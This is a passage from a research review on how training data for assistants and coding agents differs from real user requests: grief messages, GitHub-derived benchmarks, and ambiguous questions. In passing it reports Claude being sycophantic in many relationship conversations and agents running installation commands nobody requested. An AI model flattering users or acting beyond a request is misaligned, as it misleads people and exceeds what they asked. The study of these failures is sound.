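Web-derived tasks contain few messages from people in distress, so a model trained on these tasks may respond poorly to them. Average scores can hide this weakness because such messages make up only a small part of any general test.

### A question about grief and a grieving person

"How long does grief usually last?" makes a good web-derived task because many pages answer it. A user might instead type, "mums birthday today. first one without her. made the cake anyway". Like the 3am message, this contains no question that a page could answer. A good response might ask what kind of cake it was. A joke would fit next if the person replies "she'd have hated it lol", but not if they reply "dont know why i bothered". A training example with one instruction and one answer cannot show how the assistant's next response should depend on that reply.

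*From Dyads to Groups* (2026) separates informational support, which includes advice, referral and teaching, from emotional support, which includes empathy, encouragement, validation and caring. Web pages are a good source of informational support, and a grieving person may well want to know, for example, how to close their mother's bank account. They may want both kinds of support within a few minutes, so an assistant can't decide how to respond just from knowing that the topic is grief.

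Huang, Stodolska and Sultana analysed Reddit discussions about using chatbots in this way in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026). They conclude that the user and chatbot produce the support together, through validation, companionship and questions that prompt reflection. Grief forums contain kind replies to messages like the one about the cake, but someone who replies to a forum post often writes only once and has to guess at whatever the post leaves out.

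### A small share of a very large number

*How People Use ChatGPT* puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages. Silicon Canals, a news site that summarised the study, gives the total in mid-2025 as about 18 billion messages a week. Together these imply

0.019 × 18 billion ≈ 340 million messages a week.

If we invent a figure of ten user messages per conversation, there would be 34 million conversations of this kind a week. The estimate is rough because the 1.9% is an average over more than a year. It is also not a count of people in distress, since the category can include someone calmly working out how to apologise to a friend. Even so, a fault that affected one in a hundred of these messages would occur over three million times a week, yet it would barely change the score on a test that weights requests by frequency.

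Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has published two estimates for its own service, in *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) and *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Each uses a different definition.

| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *How People Use ChatGPT* | Messages about relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% of messages |
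| Anthropic, 2025 | Personal exchanges with an emotional or psychological motive, such as interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or romantic role-play | 2.9% of conversations |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Conversations in which people ask what they should do in their own lives | About 6% of conversations |

The rise from 2.9% to 6% is not a trend, because the 2025 and 2026 definitions differ. The 3am message would probably count under the 2025 definition but not the 2026 one, since its sender doesn't ask what to do. A question about whether to refinance a mortgage would count in 2026 but probably not in 2025. The 2025 study also removed content-creation tasks before counting, so it would leave out someone who wanted help writing their mother's eulogy.

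Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab built 25 classifiers for emotional signs in a conversation, such as a user sharing problems, seeking support or using affectionate language. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* reports a rate for each sign but no overall share. Most of the signs appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text, and a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of them. The 340 million messages may therefore come from far fewer people than the total suggests, some of whom rely heavily on the assistant.

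In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel, who complains that no independent source can confirm what the companies publish.

### Substitutes for private conversations

Counselling transcripts are private and expensive to prepare, so researchers mostly train support models on substitutes. The best known is ESConv, 1,300 text conversations released in 2021. In each one, a person discusses a real difficulty with a crowdworker trained to explore the problem, then offer comfort, and only then suggest what to do. *Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 146 studies of support systems and uses work on ESConv to represent the field before general-purpose models took over.

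A second source is Reddit, where people describe their troubles at length and strangers reply. A third is generated counselling sessions, in which models write one or both sides. Each of the roughly 31,600 sessions in CACTUS starts from an invented patient, a negative thought, and the healthier thought the patient should reach by the end. One model writes an intake form and a counselling plan, and another writes the whole conversation in a single pass. This has the same weakness as writing a question to fit a web page, because the ending is chosen first and the patient's replies can't change it.

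PsyDial keeps more of the original. It takes real counsellors' turns from a Chinese online service, hides everything the patients wrote, and has GPT-4o fill the gaps using complaints from public help-seeking posts. Because GPT-4o's input includes the counsellor's later turns, a patient can appear to respond to something the counsellor has not yet said.

### How generated sessions differ from human support

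*Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten datasets to test whether generated support sessions unfold as human ones do. Only ESConv was fully real. PsyDial and AnnoMI were partly real, and AnnoMI consists of counselling demonstrations that people performed for training videos. Four were existing synthetic datasets, including CACTUS, and the team generated the other three, which contain 2,050 conversations in total.

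To measure distress, Gong and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna give every turn one of 38 emotion labels, each of which converts to a distress score. As a check, two other models labelled 705 turns from ESConv, and the three models' distress scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.85. The models therefore score the text similarly, but their scores may not match how the person felt.

Responsiveness is harder to measure, because a person can feel better after a response without feeling better because of it. Gong and colleagues used conditional mutual information, which can be written as

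I(X; Y′ | Y) = H(Y′ | Y) − H(Y′ | Y, X).

Y is the help-seeker's current distress (low, medium or high), X is the supporter's strategy or emotion in the next turn, and Y′ is the help-seeker's distress after that turn. H is uncertainty in bits. The result measures how much knowing what the supporter did helps predict the help-seeker's next level of distress. If people tend to calm down after comfort but not after a question, the result is above zero.

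Chance alone also produces values above zero, so the team shuffled the supporters' turns and subtracted the average result. They shuffled turns only within the same fifth of a conversation, because otherwise two speakers following a script, with questions early and encouragement late, would look responsive without reacting to each other.

The table shows some of the results. The rate of change is how often, on average, the help-seeker's sentiment changed from one of their turns to the next.

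| Dataset | Ended positive | Rate of change | Suggestions, as a share of supporter turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv (real) | 67.3% | 0.39 | 14.5% |
| PsyDial (real counsellors) | 56.9% | 0.34 | 8.6% |
| CACTUS | 78.2% | 0.21 | 32.5% |
| SimPsyDial | 84.2% | 0.33 | 49.0% |
| PsyChain | 88.2% | 0.22 | 47.4% |
| PsychEval | 48.0% | 0.51 | 46.6% |
| New set, one model writing both sides | 60.8% | 0.24 | 17.9% |
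| New set, two models conversing | 19.5% | 0.12 | 38.2% |

In several synthetic sets, as in human support conversations, most people start out distressed and end up feeling better, but their moods change differently along the way. In the human conversations in ESConv, people first become clearly positive a little over halfway through, then fluctuate, and are positive for about half of the remaining turns. SimPsyDial's patients turn positive sooner and more often. PsychEval's patients change mood constantly because the model was prompted to write emotions that don't follow a straight line. When two models conversed without a shared script, 44% of the patients never changed sentiment.

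All eight synthetic collections (the team split one of its sets in two for this analysis) had less varied paths than ESConv and a weaker link between the supporter's emotion and the person's next state. Six also had a weaker link between the supporter's strategy and that state. But even in ESConv, where both speakers are people, the strategy link is only 0.039 bits out of a possible 1.58 for three levels of distress, so the kind of response predicts very little. Much of what makes a response helpful must lie in its wording, which a list of eight strategies cannot capture.

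The share of suggestions matters more for training. It is higher in every synthetic collection than in ESConv, and more than three times as high in three of them. A model trained on these sessions could learn to give advice far more often than human supporters do. In ESConv, distress did fall after 48% of suggestions, more often than after any other strategy. But ESConv's supporters learned to leave suggestions until last, when many people would already have been calming down.

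ESConv is an imperfect reference. Its supporters are peers, who often mention their own experiences. Professional counsellors avoid this, and most of the synthetic sets imitate professionals. ESConv also contains no conversations with a chatbot. People may tell a machine things that they wouldn't tell a crowdworker, or skip pleasantries, so the study can't show how much generated sessions differ from logged requests. Gong and colleagues also didn't train an assistant on any of the ten datasets, so the harm to assistants is a reasonable inference that they didn't test.

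Chatbot logs could provide a better reference. Anthropic (2026) reports early results from an Oxford group that studied Claude conversations through a tool that shows only aggregate figures. Users were more positive when Claude was warmer, but the warmth may have cheered them up, or cheerful users may have received warmer responses. Turn-by-turn measurements like those of Gong and colleagues would help separate these explanations.

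### What better instructions repaired

Gong and colleagues then tested whether the generated sessions went wrong only because the prompt hadn't described the right process. For each fault, GPT-4o wrote 100 conversations with the original prompt and 100 with a prompt that described what was missing.

| Measure | Original prompt | Detailed prompt | ESConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations ending positive | 53% | 58% | 67% |
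| Point at which recovery begins | 26% of the way | 38% | 56% |
| Divergence from ESConv's mix of emotional paths | 0.083 | 0.041 | 0 |
| Evenness of strategies (1 = all equally common) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Strategy link, in bits | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.039 |
| Emotion link, in bits | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.019 |
| Average change in distress after a supporter's turn | −0.009 | −0.009 | −0.041 |

The detailed prompts improved the overall shape of the conversations but did little to connect one turn to the next. A model can follow an instruction to delay recovery by planning ahead. Making each turn depend on the last is harder when the same model writes both sides and has already planned where the conversation will go. Newer models had the same difficulty. With GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the detailed prompts closed less than 15% of the gap on each of the two links and on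 the relief that followed each turn.

These experiments changed only the prompt. A developer could instead train a model on real help-seekers' messages and have it play that side alone.

### People who are harder to help

Heo, Jin and Jo (2026), in *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, used 11,066 Reddit dialogues from large communities such as r/offmychest and r/mentalhealth to train a simulated help-seeker rather than a supporter. Nine features describe each person, including how much they resist advice, how engaged they are, how much they disclose and how long their messages are. The researchers deliberately kept rude and very short messages, but they filtered dialogues partly by upvotes, which may have removed the posts that readers found least sympathetic.

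In these blind-alley conversations, supporters often apologised repeatedly to people who resisted and kept questioning people who barely engaged. Heo and colleagues tested seven supporter models, which scored much worse than they had with ESC-Judge, an existing simulator whose help-seekers are more cooperative. The models' ranking also changed, so a developer who tests only with cooperative help-seekers could choose the wrong model.

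Two graduate students in clinical psychology also rated 60 of the dialogues on the same five-point scales, in case the model judge was giving low marks to any unhappy conversation. The students' ratings fell even more than the judge's on most measures, including drops of 1.6 points for suggestions, 1.9 for informativeness and 0.9 for comforting.

The two largest drops are hard to interpret. A supporter who gives fewer suggestions to someone who keeps rejecting them may be doing the right thing, but the scale counts it as a loss of skill. One of the scales in *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026) has a similar problem. It gives 2 out of 5 to a relevant response that lacks concrete information or guidance, and a response that simply listens could fit that description. The drop in comforting is better evidence of a real weakness, because someone who resists advice may still need comfort.

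### Advice before listening

Guidance on emotional support usually puts advice last. *PEER* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train support models to explore the problem first, then offer reassurance, and then move to action. Guidance quoted in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) recommends asking whether the person wants ideas or only someone to listen.

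*All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that assistants advise too early. In the study, GPT-4.1 played seven people who had just learned that a relative has dementia. Each talked to four assistants, for 28 conversations in total, and GPT-5.4 counted the assistants' mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 started solving problems before exploring the situation an average of 0.7 times per conversation, compared with once for GPT-4.1 and 4.3 times for Mistral Medium. The assistants also wrote between 1.8 and 3.3 times as much as the help-seekers. However, GPT-5.4 found no case of an assistant rushing past an emotion.

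This is a small study with simulated people, a model judge and models that newer ones have since replaced. It also has no human supporters for comparison, and people give advice early too. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), experts reviewed sessions in which peer supporters, with help from a language model, talked to a simulated client. The experts recommended that the supporters slow down their advice and spend more time on reflective listening. If people commonly advise too soon, a model could learn the habit from ordinary human writing, without training on tasks made from web text.

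### Preference training and written rules

Web-derived tasks are only one possible cause of this behaviour. Developers also train assistants on judgements of which responses are better, and many write guidelines for how an assistant should behave and train it to follow them. Either kind of training could affect responses to distressed people more than the original mix of tasks does.

Gong and colleagues' prompts told the counsellor to validate the patient's feelings, and affirmation made up 44% to 50% of the counsellor's turns. In PsychEval, whose prompt emphasises questions and techniques, the figure was 2%. These few lines of instruction were in the prompt and not part of training, but the results show that models can readily offer comfort when asked. A shortage of comforting examples therefore can't be the whole reason that assistants give advice instead.

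Preference training could also explain the long, advice-filled responses, because judges often favour answers that look comprehensive, as Feuer and Hegde found with their model judge. People's own ratings have other faults. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) reports that people like AI's empathic responses even though these tend to follow a template. Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations found that users tend to rate exchanges favourably even when the exchanges could undermine their judgement. Training on such ratings could make an assistant more pleasing without making it more helpful. *RLVER* (2025) instead uses emotion scores as the reward. This targets the person's mood more directly but could still favour whatever cheers them up fastest.

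Anthropic's 2026 guidance study gives the clearest example of a developer changing this kind of behaviour. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree or to praise, in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall. The company identified how users push back in these conversations and wrote synthetic scenarios based on those patterns. Claude produced two responses to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions, and less often on other topics too. Anthropic doesn't claim that this training caused the improvement, since much else changed between the two models.

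If the training did help, the choice of requests was part of the reason. Anthropic already had written principles, but Claude still gave way under pressure until the company built scenarios from what users actually do. Rules and preference scores can only shape responses to requests used in training, so a developer who applies them only to tidy questions may never find out how the assistant treats the person with the cake.

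The present evidence suggests that preference training and rules explain how much advice an assistant gives and how long its responses are better than missing data does. Mistral Medium had about six times as many instances of early problem-solving as two of the other models, although all four presumably learned from much the same web text. The case for missing data is stronger for responsiveness, which detailed instructions barely improved. An experiment could separate the two explanations by training two copies of one model with the same rules and reward, one on web-derived requests and the other on real messages from distressed people who had agreed to share them. Researchers could then compare how soon each copy offers advice and whether it stops when the person doesn't want any.

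## How do agents' training tasks differ from what users ask of them?

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. Developers train many of these agents on detailed public bug reports, but users tend to leave most of those details out of their requests. The agent often has to find what is missing by searching the user's program, which an assistant with only the user's messages can't do.

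### How a bug report becomes a training task

GitHub is a website that hosts software projects, many of them public. People report bugs or request features by writing issues. A programmer can then propose changes to the code in a pull request, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. Many pull requests also add tests, which are small programs that check whether the software behaves as it should.

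*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned these records into tasks for agents, with the issue as the instruction, the merged change as the solution, and the tests as the means of scoring. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then kept only the tasks where at least one test failed without the change and passed with it, which left 2,294. The agent receives the issue and the old code but not the tests, and it succeeds only if all the relevant tests pass on its version.

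The same method produces training data. Jimenez and colleagues collected 19,000 more issues and their fixes from 37 other projects for a model to imitate. Reinforcement learning also needs the tests, because they determine the reward. Usually, the agent earns a reward of 1 only if every required test passes, a rule that *SWE-World* (2026) sets out formally. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a released model, describes more than 10,000 training environments built from issues and pull requests in nine programming languages. *Longtail-SWE* (November 2026) extends the method to less common languages and still uses only merged pull requests that link to a single issue.

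*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich et al., 2026) shows how much this method discards. The team started with 29.5 million pull requests. About 8.6 million included tests, and only 9% of those also linked to an issue. After further filtering and attempts to run the code, 41,349 working tasks remained. The team then kept only tasks whose issues were rated clear enough to act on by all three model judges, which removed another 20%. The final collection has 32,079 tasks.

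These training tasks are selected in much the same way as those in FineInstructions, which kept a request only if a web page could answer it. Here, a problem becomes a task only if someone described it publicly, someone else fixed it and a program can check the fix. A question like "What does this function do?" leads to no merged change and no test, so this method cannot turn it into a task.

Vague issues can make scoring unfair, so developers have a good reason to remove them. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that many of the original SWE-bench issues had several valid interpretations, but the hidden tests accepted only one. OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 tasks and released 500 with clear issues and fair tests as SWE-bench Verified. *daVinci-Env* (2026), a collection of training environments, also leaves out pull requests whose issue is missing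 or empty. However, removing vague issues makes the tasks less like the requests of someone typing in a hurry.

However, the filters miss many underspecified issues. When Badertdinov and colleagues tested theirs on issues people had already labelled, a single judge caught only about 10% of the underspecified ones. Three judges should catch more, but many underspecified issues probably remain in the training data.

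Badertdinov and colleagues also released more than 120,000 tasks from pull requests without a linked issue. A model wrote each problem description from the pull request and its code changes. Using these pull requests widens the range of work, but the descriptions can reveal part of the solution because the model was shown it. In a check of 509 such descriptions, 23% contained implementation details that the reference description did not.

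### What developers ask coding agents

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects requests from developers who installed a tool that records their sessions with coding agents and who published the recordings with their code. By September 2026, the dataset had almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user prompts. Only about 24% of the prompts were requests for new code or help with a fault, the kinds of work that the GitHub recipe covers best. Another 18% were requests to explain existing code, and 13% concerned Git, which tracks a project's versions. The classifier labeled almost a third of the prompts "other", partly because it processed each one without the surrounding conversation.

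*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared requests for the same kinds of work. It took the opening request from each of the 5,851 sessions in an earlier release of SWE-chat and kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or debugging. More than half of these contained text written by an agent or another tool, such as a plan the agent had produced earlier. Removing them left 718 requests that people had written themselves.

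The team compared these with 1,229 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection that covers more programming languages. A model classified the information in each request by type. Among the real requests, 88% contained a problem statement and at most a little context, such as a link, compared with 7% of the benchmark tasks. This difference alone implies a total variation distance of at least 0.81 between the two sets. The table shows how often each type of supporting information appeared.

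| Information | Real requests | Benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes: what should happen instead | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bug fixes: steps that reproduce the fault | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bug fixes: software versions and other environment details | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| New features: why the user wants the feature | 8.9% | 96.1% |

The requests also differed in style. About 87% of the real requests were casual and 51% contained commands, while 94% of the benchmark tasks were formal and 89% consisted mainly of statements. Kim and colleagues found no consistent difference in how certain the writers sounded or whether they wrote in the first person.

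Real requests are less complete than GitHub issues, but not always short. They average 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 for four standard benchmarks. Kim and colleagues count error messages as part of the problem statement, so a request can be long but contain only one kind of information, as when a user pastes in a page of errors and adds "fix this".

The comparison also makes users seem less forthcoming than they are, because it covers only their opening messages. A developer may explain the rest in a later message, whereas someone filing a GitHub issue is writing for strangers and tries to include everything at once. SWE-chat's users are early adopters working on public projects, and people who work on a company's private code may write differently.

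### The same repair, requested in two ways

One of the RealSWE tasks concerns Sphinx, a program that turns text files into documentation. Its short version reads "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing", followed by a warning that the glossary already has an entry for "mysql". Kim and colleagues produced this wording from a GitHub issue to resemble what a user might type. The table compares it with an invented detailed version.

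| Information | Detailed issue | Short request | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Sphinx reports "MySQL" and "mysql" as duplicates | Says the same, with the warning | Find the code that prints the warning |
| Desired behaviour | They should be two separate terms | Missing | Infer it from the wording, or ask |
| Steps to reproduce | Commands that build the documentation | Missing | Write a glossary with both terms and build it |
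| Environment | Versions of Sphinx and Python | Missing | Check what is installed |

The agent can recover the last two rows in about a minute, but the desired behaviour is harder to determine. Sphinx could treat "MySQL" and "mysql" as different terms, or it could keep treating them as one term and combine their entries without a warning. Either change would remove the error. The phrase "caused by different casing" suggests that the user wants separate terms, but it doesn't rule out the other option.

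Before changing anything, the agent should check whether existing documents use "mysql" to link to "MySQL", since separating the terms could break those links. If keeping the links conflicts with having two entries, the agent has to ask which the user prefers or guess, because the files don't contain that information. Either repair would probably fail a hidden test written for the other.

### What the missing details cost

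To measure the effect of incomplete requests, Kim and colleagues needed tasks that contained every kind of information, so they could remove one kind at a time. They found 302 such tasks and added 101 bug fixes that lacked only environment details, which they filled in themselves. After quality checks, 381 tasks remained. A model rewrote the text in the style of SWE-chat's users without changing code or error messages. The team then removed information until the mix matched real requests, leaving nearly three-quarters of the tasks with only a problem statement.

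Seven models attempted each task three times in its original form and three times in the realistic form. All seven did worse on the realistic requests, and their average success rate fell from 46.8% to 40.4%. The drop was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for new features. The models' ranking also changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth place to second.

The researchers then tested four of the models on bug fixes, removing one more kind of information at each step. The table gives the models' average success rates.

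| Version of the request | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original issue | 56.3% |
| Same information in a user's style | 56.2% |
| Without additional context | 54.5% |
| Also without environment details | 55.2% |
| Also without steps to reproduce the fault | 54.4% |
| Also without the desired behaviour | 46.4% |

Nearly all the loss came from the last step, which significantly reduced every model's score. For new features, the user's reason for wanting the feature mattered most, but removing it lowered scores by only 3.4 points on average, and the effect varied between models.

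Changing the style of a request alters its wording but not its information, so it is the best test here of whether agents depend on the form of their training tasks. The change made no difference on bug fixes and lowered success on new features by 1.8 points, which was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that agents can handle casual requests even if they learned from formal issues.

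The 6.4-point drop from missing information doesn't show that training on detailed issues made the agents worse at handling incomplete requests, because a human programmer who doesn't know what the user wants will also make more mistakes. Researchers could test for this effect by training two copies of a model on the same repairs, one with full issues and the other with requests like those in SWE-chat, and then testing both on incomplete requests.

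The drop may also be larger than what users experience. Kim and colleagues removed the desired behaviour from every task they reduced to a problem statement, whether or not it was obvious, while real users may leave it out mainly when they think it is obvious. Some of the repairs that failed the hidden tests may have been reasonable. The team also didn't test the strongest models available, which may be better at working out what a user means.

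### Building tests from real work

Instead of rewriting GitHub issues, researchers can start from records of work that people have done. Three recent benchmarks do this in different ways.

| Benchmark | Starting material | What the agent receives | Who or what scores it | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealClawBench | 110,170 sessions with an agent | A rewritten user request | A program | 281 |
| K-Bench | About 18,000 sessions with a scientific agent | The user's first message and attachments, unchanged | Three model judges | 178 |
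| TerminalWorld | 80,870 recordings of people typing commands | An instruction that a model wrote from the recording | A program | 1,530 |

Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) built the tasks in *RealClawBench* from sessions with OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent. For each task, they reconstructed the user's files, rewrote the request to make sense on its own, and wrote a program to check the result. The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 65.8% of the tasks.

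Only 13% of the sessions that remained after basic cleaning passed the quality checks and had results that a program could score. The team dropped tasks that required taste, such as judging whether a page looks good, and tasks that relied on private services the team couldn't imitate. Tasks that depended on passwords or on what was on the user's screen were also more likely to drop out. All the sessions came from employees of one organisation, so even the full log covers a narrow group of users.

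Lv and colleagues checked that the final tasks resembled the source sessions in task type, number of user turns, number of tools available and number of tool calls. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was below 0.05 bits for each. They didn't compare how complete the requests were, which the rewriting changes most. About 92% of the finished instructions specify something like a file path, format or quantity, but the rewriting may have added some of these details, since a checking program needs a specified location to check. RealClawBench is therefore better evidence of what work these users wanted done than of how they asked for it.

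*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) kept the users' original wording. The researchers drew 200 random sessions from a service for scientists and gave nine models each user's opening message with any attached files. In the shortest quarter of the requests, the median length was 96 bytes, roughly one sentence. They dropped 22 sessions that at least one model did not complete. Some models refuse certain scientific requests on safety grounds, so sensitive questions were probably more likely to be dropped.

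They also dropped every later message, so a model that asked a sensible question would never have received an answer. There were no reference solutions, so the scores depend on the judges, who rated the work out of 10. A score of 8 meant that a scientist would accept the work after minor edits. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, 8.04, but two of the three judges preferred Claude Opus 5. The judges largely agreed on the overall ranking of the models but not on how many did acceptable work.

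The tasks in *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) are based on real work, but a model wrote the requests. The team started with recordings that people had shared of their terminal sessions. The model inferred each person's goal and wrote an instruction for reaching it, including the exact files to produce. The team removed sessions that were very short or exploratory, sessions that used a text editor inside the terminal, and work they couldn't reproduce, such as anything that needed Windows. They also note that most of the recordings were planned demonstrations. The tasks are therefore unlikely to include exploring a broken server to find out what is wrong, although this is a natural time to ask an agent for help. The best model completed 62.5% of a manually checked set of 200 tasks.

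### Corrections and discarded work

In SWE-chat's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. They interrupted it in another 4.5% of turns, and it stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. Across all the agents in SWE-chat, 59% of the code they wrote ended up in the saved version of the project, and users deleted most of the rest.

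Baumann and colleagues describe some sessions in which the agent made wrong assumptions or took actions that nobody requested. One user asked for a change to a README, the file that introduces a project, and the agent started running installation commands. The user stopped it and resent the request word for word. In another session, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite repeated corrections, because it never checked its assumption about which setting mattered.

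These cases show that agents make such mistakes, but not how often an incomplete request is the cause. The README request was apparently clear enough for the user to repeat it unchanged. Many corrections may also be ordinary collaboration, since people often discover what they want by seeing a first attempt. A model judge scored 87.5% of sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success, but the data often omit sessions in which the user abandoned all the agent's work. A better test would compare how often the same users correct an agent after complete and incomplete requests for similar work.

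### Can agents find the details themselves?

RealSWE partly supports the counterargument that a good agent doesn't need a detailed request, because it can read the code, run it and work out the rest. Removing the steps to reproduce a fault, the environment details and the additional context lowered the success rate by only 1.8 points in total. Even with realistic requests, the seven models kept about 86% of their original success rate. Six took more steps, but only 1.8% more on average, and the seventh took slightly fewer.

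The reply is weaker for the desired behaviour, the omission of which lowered performance by 8 points. A project's files record what the program does and often what its developers intended, but the user may want something else. Kim and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask the user for the missing behaviour or infer it, then add it to the task description before starting work. Inferring it saves the user time, but the agent is still guessing what the user wants.

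Whether an agent should interrupt the user with a question depends partly on how long it will work before the user sees the result. Half of the Claude Code turns in SWE-chat took about 20 seconds or less. In turns that short, trying something and being corrected may be quicker than asking. The longest 0.1% of turns took 55 minutes or more, and a wrong guess at the start of one could waste most of that time.

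The GitHub recipe gives an agent practice at searching files but little reason to ask the user questions. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a study of how to train coding agents, the agent can view a file, edit a file, run a command, run the tests or submit its work. It has no tool for asking the user anything, and the person who wrote the issue isn't there to answer. Baumann and colleagues report that two newer benchmarks, SWE-Together and SWE-Interact, use SWE-chat to build tasks with a simulated user. There, an agent could ask whether "MySQL" and "mysql" should be separate terms, and training could reward it for asking only when the files don't contain the answer.

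## What happens when a request is ambiguous?

Unlike a coding agent, an assistant in an ordinary chat usually can't look up details the user left out, so it has to guess, ask, or write a response that covers several possibilities. Assistants usually guess. Whether they should ask instead depends on how bad a wrong guess would be for the user.

### Ambiguous and underspecified requests

"Who played Annie?", an example from *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026), is ambiguous because it has more than one reasonable interpretation. Different actresses had the part in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. "Write me a resume" has only one sensible meaning, but it is underspecified because the assistant doesn't know where the user has worked. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) gives it as an example of a request so incomplete that no first response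 could settle it.

An assistant can handle the request about the actresses without asking anything, by naming all three. For the résumé, it can't list every possible version, so it has to ask for the facts or leave blanks for the user to fill in. Many real requests have both problems, and researchers often treat the two as one.

### Why web-derived tasks leave out the questions

Suppose a pipeline starts from a page about the 1982 film *Annie*. If the instruction has to be self-contained, the model that writes it will add the missing detail, which removes the ambiguity before training starts: "Who played Annie in the 1982 film?" Pairing the shorter question, "Who played Annie?", with the same page would be worse, because it would train the assistant to assume that everyone means the 1982 film.

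No web page contains the work history of the user who wants a résumé, so the pipeline would either discard that request or pair it with somebody else's résumé. Either way, the training set has almost no examples where the right response is to ask the user a question. Filters that remove unclear instructions, like the one Zhu and colleagues use in attributed grounding, make such examples even rarer.

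Web text could supply examples of clarifying questions. People on question-and-answer sites often ask a poster for more detail before replying, and Su and Cardie mention an earlier dataset, ClarQ, that collects such questions from Stack Exchange. A pipeline that keeps only the original question and the final answer loses these exchanges.

### How often assistants ask

Shaikh and colleagues compared three sets of English conversations. In two of them, WildChat and logs from Microsoft's search assistant Bing Chat, people talk to OpenAI's models. In the third, MultiWOZ, a person plays the assistant. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to label what each turn did, such as asking what an earlier message meant (a clarification), asking for something further (a follow-up) or correcting a misunderstanding.

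Users sought or gave clarification in 6% of their turns with models, and the models did so in 2% of theirs. The paper concludes that models are a third as likely as humans to start a clarification, but this compares users with assistants, who have different roles. In MultiWOZ, the people playing the assistant also clarified in only 2% of turns, so by this measure models clarified about as often as people in the same role.

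Other differences are better supported. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. Models gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. About 23% of users' turns with models were rewordings or corrections, compared with 7% of their turns with people. The tasks in the three sets differ, which may account for part of these gaps.

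Users were more likely to reword or correct something right after doing so than at the start of a conversation. The chance rose from 12% to 30% in WildChat and from 8% to 32% in Bing Chat. A hard task or a demanding user could cause both the early and the later corrections, so this doesn't show that an early question from the assistant would have prevented the later ones.

The team then built a test called Rifts from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. They trained a model to predict, from the request alone, how the user would continue, and picked requests for which its prediction was confident and correct. Where the prediction was a correction or a clarification, an assistant gets credit only if it asks a clarifying question. The seven models tested averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from choosing at random. They scored 96% on requests that needed no question and 2% on the rest.

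The scoring is harsh. "What causes tailbone pain?" is one of the requests that supposedly call for a clarifying question, though many people would rather have a list of causes. Another is for a prediction of a football match, and nothing the user could add would tell the assistant how the teams have been playing.

Shaikh and colleagues also used a prediction model to decide when to add a prompt telling Llama 3.1 8B to ask questions, which raised its score to 54%. Some of that gain is unsurprising, because similar prediction models had chosen the test requests. But even a small model could evidently ask when told to.

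### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

Su and Cardie tested whether models fail to ask because they don't notice the ambiguity. They gave ten models 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset, whose annotators had marked 575 of these questions as ambiguous. In the first setting, the models responded to the questions. In the second, they judged whether each question was ambiguous. In the third, another model read the responses from the first setting and recorded whether each contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. Su and Cardie ran the tests with and without Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. The table averages the results over the ten models.

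| What the models did | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Called an ambiguous question ambiguous | 61.9% | 59.1% |
| Called a clear question ambiguous | 49.4% | 38.5% |
| Asked for clarification of an ambiguous question | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Asked for clarification of a clear question | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Models judge questions ambiguous far more often than they ask for clarification, but many of those judgments are wrong. Without documents, GPT-4.1 flagged 75.5% of the ambiguous questions and 51.8% of the clear ones as ambiguous, while Qwen2.5-14B barely distinguished between them, flagging 69.7% and 68.2%. A model that asked for clarification whenever it judged a request ambiguous would often waste users' time by asking about clear requests.

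The first setting also discouraged clarifying questions, because its prompt included an instruction to answer directly. The model that sorted the responses had no category for answers covering several interpretations, so naming all three actresses would have counted the same as guessing one.

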